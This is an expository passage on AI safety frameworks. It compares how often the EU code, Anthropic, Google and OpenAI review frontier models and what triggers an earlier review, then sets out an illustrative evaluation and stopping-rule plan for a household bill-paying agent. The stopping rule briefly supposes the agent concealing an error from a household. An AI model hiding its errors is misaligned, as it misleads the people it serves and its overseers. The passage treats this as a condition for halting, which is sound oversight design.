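Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to publishing a risk report every three to six months, describing the situation on a date no more than 30 days before publication. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) ties new assessments to changes in the company's models and sets no calendar interval. Its alert thresholds should give warning if a model might reach a critical capability level before the next assessment. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI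 commits to considering at least every six months whether its reports need updating.

| Framework | Regular review | What triggers an earlier one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU code | Model report every 6 months for the most capable models; company's safety framework every 12 months | Material changes in the model or its use, serious incidents or near misses, or evidence that the assessment was inaccurate |
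| Anthropic | Risk report every 3–6 months | Public release of a significantly more capable model, or an internal model with significantly greater risks |
| Google | No fixed interval | A new version whose greater capability could undermine the case for its safety |
| OpenAI | Considers an update at least every 6 months, according to Blockport | Material changes in capability, or new integrations that raise risk |

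A trigger works only if someone notices that it has been met. Under the EU code, developers must run lighter tests between full assessments, at points they can define by time, computing power used in training, or the number of people with access. If a developer deliberately changes a model in a way that requires a new report, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change.

More frequent reviews are not always better. In October 2024, Anthropic lengthened the interval between its evaluations from three months to six, after finishing one round three days late (Anthropic, 2026). The company said the delay had improved the tests and that it wanted to avoid rushed work. It also admitted that it could not use its methods to predict confidently how much safety margin remained as models grew.

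AI progress has sped up since then. At the recent pace, the length of tasks agents can complete more than triples in six months and grows tenfold in a year. A twelve-month interval therefore looks too long for a company's overall safety plan unless the triggers work well. A six-month interval may be reasonable for a model that rarely changes and has a narrow use.

### A worked specification for a household finance agent

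Suppose a company has built an agent that pays a household's bills, forecasts its bank balance and suggests changes to its savings and loans. The company wants to offer it to 100,000 households for a year without asking them to approve every payment. The company expects to replace the underlying model about every four months. The numbers below are illustrative.

| Risk | Horizon | Test | Baseline |
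| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong payments | 30,000 payments | Many varied simulated households | The bank's automatic payments |
| Decline over long use | 12 simulated months | 300 runs, checked monthly | A fresh copy with the same accounts and notes |
| Bad balance forecasts | 1 week, 1 month, 3 months and 12 months ahead | CRPS at each lead time | The better of today's balance and the household's usual seasonal pattern |
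| Harm from advice or payments | 1, 6 and 12 months after starting | Randomised trial with 8,000 households | Households that manage their own money |
| Bad long-term plans | 10 years or more | Stated uncertainty, reversibility and response to new facts | The historical range of outcomes |

Even if the 30,000 test payments contain no serious error, the true error rate could be just under 1 in 10,000. With 20 payments a month for each of the 100,000 households, that would mean about 2,400 serious errors a year, so the company also needs to limit the damage from each one. For instance, it could delay payments to new recipients by 24 hours so that households have time to cancel them.

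The cost–loss model can help determine when the agent should ask for approval. If asking takes $1 worth of someone's time and a wrong payment would lose $200, the agent should ask whenever the chance of an error is above 0.5%. For a $5,000 payment that the household couldn't recover, the threshold is 0.02%. Checking that an agent's probabilities are accurate at that level would take a very large number of payments, so a fixed rule, such as always asking above $1,000, is safer.

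The company should begin with 200 households that approve every payment for a month. It should then run the randomised trial, with 4,000 households using the agent under a spending limit and 4,000 managing their money as before. If 10% of households normally miss a bill within six months, the trial has about an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 12%. Evaluators should also compare fees, debts and savings, because an agent could pay every bill on time and still recommend expensive loans. With the households' consent, evaluators could use bank records to follow people who stop using the agent.

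When a new model arrives during the trial, the company should first give it to a random half of the households that use the agent, so that evaluators can compare the two models directly. The twelve-month results will describe the product as households use it, including changes of model.

The wider release should wait for the six-month results, and the trial should continue after the release. The trial households will then be at least six months ahead of everyone else. If a harm takes eight months to appear, evaluators could see it in the trial when the other households have used the agent for at most two months, which leaves time to act.

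The company should write the stopping rule before the trial starts. If the agent conceals an error from a household, or causes an unrecoverable loss of more than $1,000, every household goes back to approving each payment until the company has found and fixed the cause. Evaluators also compare the two groups after one, three and six months, and stop the trial if significantly more households with the agent have missed bills. If each comparison has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one could be as high as 14%. That may be acceptable here, since missing a real harm would lose many households money, while a false alarm would only cause some delay. The company should not bring the wider release forward even if results at three months are good, because slower harms would have had no time to appear.

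The assessment should expire after six months, or sooner if the company materially changes the model, lets the agent trade shares, offers it to people in serious debt, or learns of a serious incident involving a similar agent.

The published report should give the raw results for the agent and each baseline at every horizon, with the number of cases and the margin of error. It should name the model versions and state how many households left and when, as well as the longest period observed. For later months, the company should publish dated probabilities, such as a 3% chance of having to stop the agent within three months and 7% within six. It should later publish what happened, so that people can judge its forecasts once there are enough of them.
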